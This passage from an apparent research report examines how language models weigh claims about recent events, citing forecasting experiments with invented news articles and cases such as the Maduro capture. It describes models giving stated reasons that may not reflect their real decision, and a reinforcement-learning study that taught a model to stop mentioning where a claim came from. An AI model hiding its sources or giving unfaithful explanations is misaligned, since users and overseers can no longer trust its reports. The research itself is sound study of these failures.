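ChatGPT accepted bixonimania as real but not the capture of Maduro. The obvious difference is that the raid contradicted the model's training data, in which Maduro was president and free, while nothing in that data could have ruled out a rare eye condition with an unfamiliar name. The plausible passages about Phobos and the implanted stories about recent events fit the same pattern. Models seem to judge a claim mainly by how well it agrees with what they learned in training and to give much less weight to how the text came to exist, but back inference requires considering both.

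However, agreement with existing knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Pham and Tran recall that in 2024 a search engine's AI advised users to put glue in pizza sauce and to eat a rock a day, advice it had taken from a forum joke and a satirical article. Both claims plainly conflict with common knowledge, but the AI's task was to summarise what it had found.

The effect of the task is clearest in a study of AI forecasting. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, gave models invented but realistic news articles along with genuine ones, then asked for forecasts about share prices, politics, sport and the economy. On the share price questions, a single invented article reversed 82% of the forecasts it contradicted. A genuine article in the same position changed the model's forecast about a third as often.

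When asked separately whether each article was fabricated, four models said yes for 98% of the invented ones. But when they explained forecasts based on a single search, they questioned the invented event only 6% of the time and gave it as the reason for the forecast 95% of the time.

The models also called 46% of the genuine articles fabricated, so a forecaster who discarded every article they doubted would lose nearly half of the real news. Their doubts were weak evidence on their own. The models were only about 2.1 times as likely to call an invented article fabricated as a genuine one, which is about one bit of evidence. If one article in 100 is invented, an article that a model calls fabricated still has a 98% chance of being genuine.

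The models did much better when they could compare articles. When told that exactly one of five articles was invented, they picked it 94% of the time. They could evidently rank the articles by how suspicious they were, but were poor at judging how suspicious a recent article must be before it is probably false. In the notation of this report, they had some information about *s*/*x* and a poor estimate of *m*. Griffiths and Tenenbaum reached a similar conclusion about people and coincidences.

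Zhang and Stadie did not vary how improbable the invented events were, so their experiment can't show whether a less probable story would have met more resistance. *ClashEval* and *Task Matters* suggest that it would.

### Why a stated reason may not be the real one

A chatbot may blame misinformation without having weighed the possible explanations and found misinformation the most likely. The Tow Center's test suggests that this happened with the Maduro question, since ChatGPT's answer changed once it searched the web. Perplexity's case is less clear. A spokesman told WIRED that the question had been marked as "likely fraud", so the system spent less computation on it and may have used old data. The question was therefore flagged for its wording or context, before the model wrote its reply about "sensational claims".

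The explanations may instead be a result of the denial. Once a model has written that an event did not happen, it has to continue from that statement, and people who deny a rumour usually go on to explain how it started. The model would then mention misinformation because that is what usually follows a denial, even if misinformation played no part in the decision to deny the event.

Genuine doubt can also fail to affect the forecast. One forecasting system that Zhang and Stadie rebuilt has ten AI agents and a supervisor model that reads their forecasts. In 29% of runs, the supervisor noted that the invented event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. But the system let the supervisor replace the agents' average forecast only when it was highly confident, which happened in 10 of 300 runs.

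The best way to check a stated reason is to change the supposed cause and see whether the answer changes. If Copilot rejected the articles about Comey because it did not recognise MSNOW, it should have been more likely to accept the same story from a network it recognised. Hua and colleagues ran a more direct test of the same kind by adjusting activations, but this requires access to the model's internals.

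A model's silence about where a claim came from is no more reliable as evidence of what it believes than a reason it states. Sutradhar and Roger used reinforcement learning to reward their model for acting on a false claim without mentioning that the claim came from the prompt. The model then mentioned the prompt less often, but they warn that this makes its answers harder to trust as a measure of belief. It might have come to accept the claims more deeply, or it might only have learned not to say where they came from.
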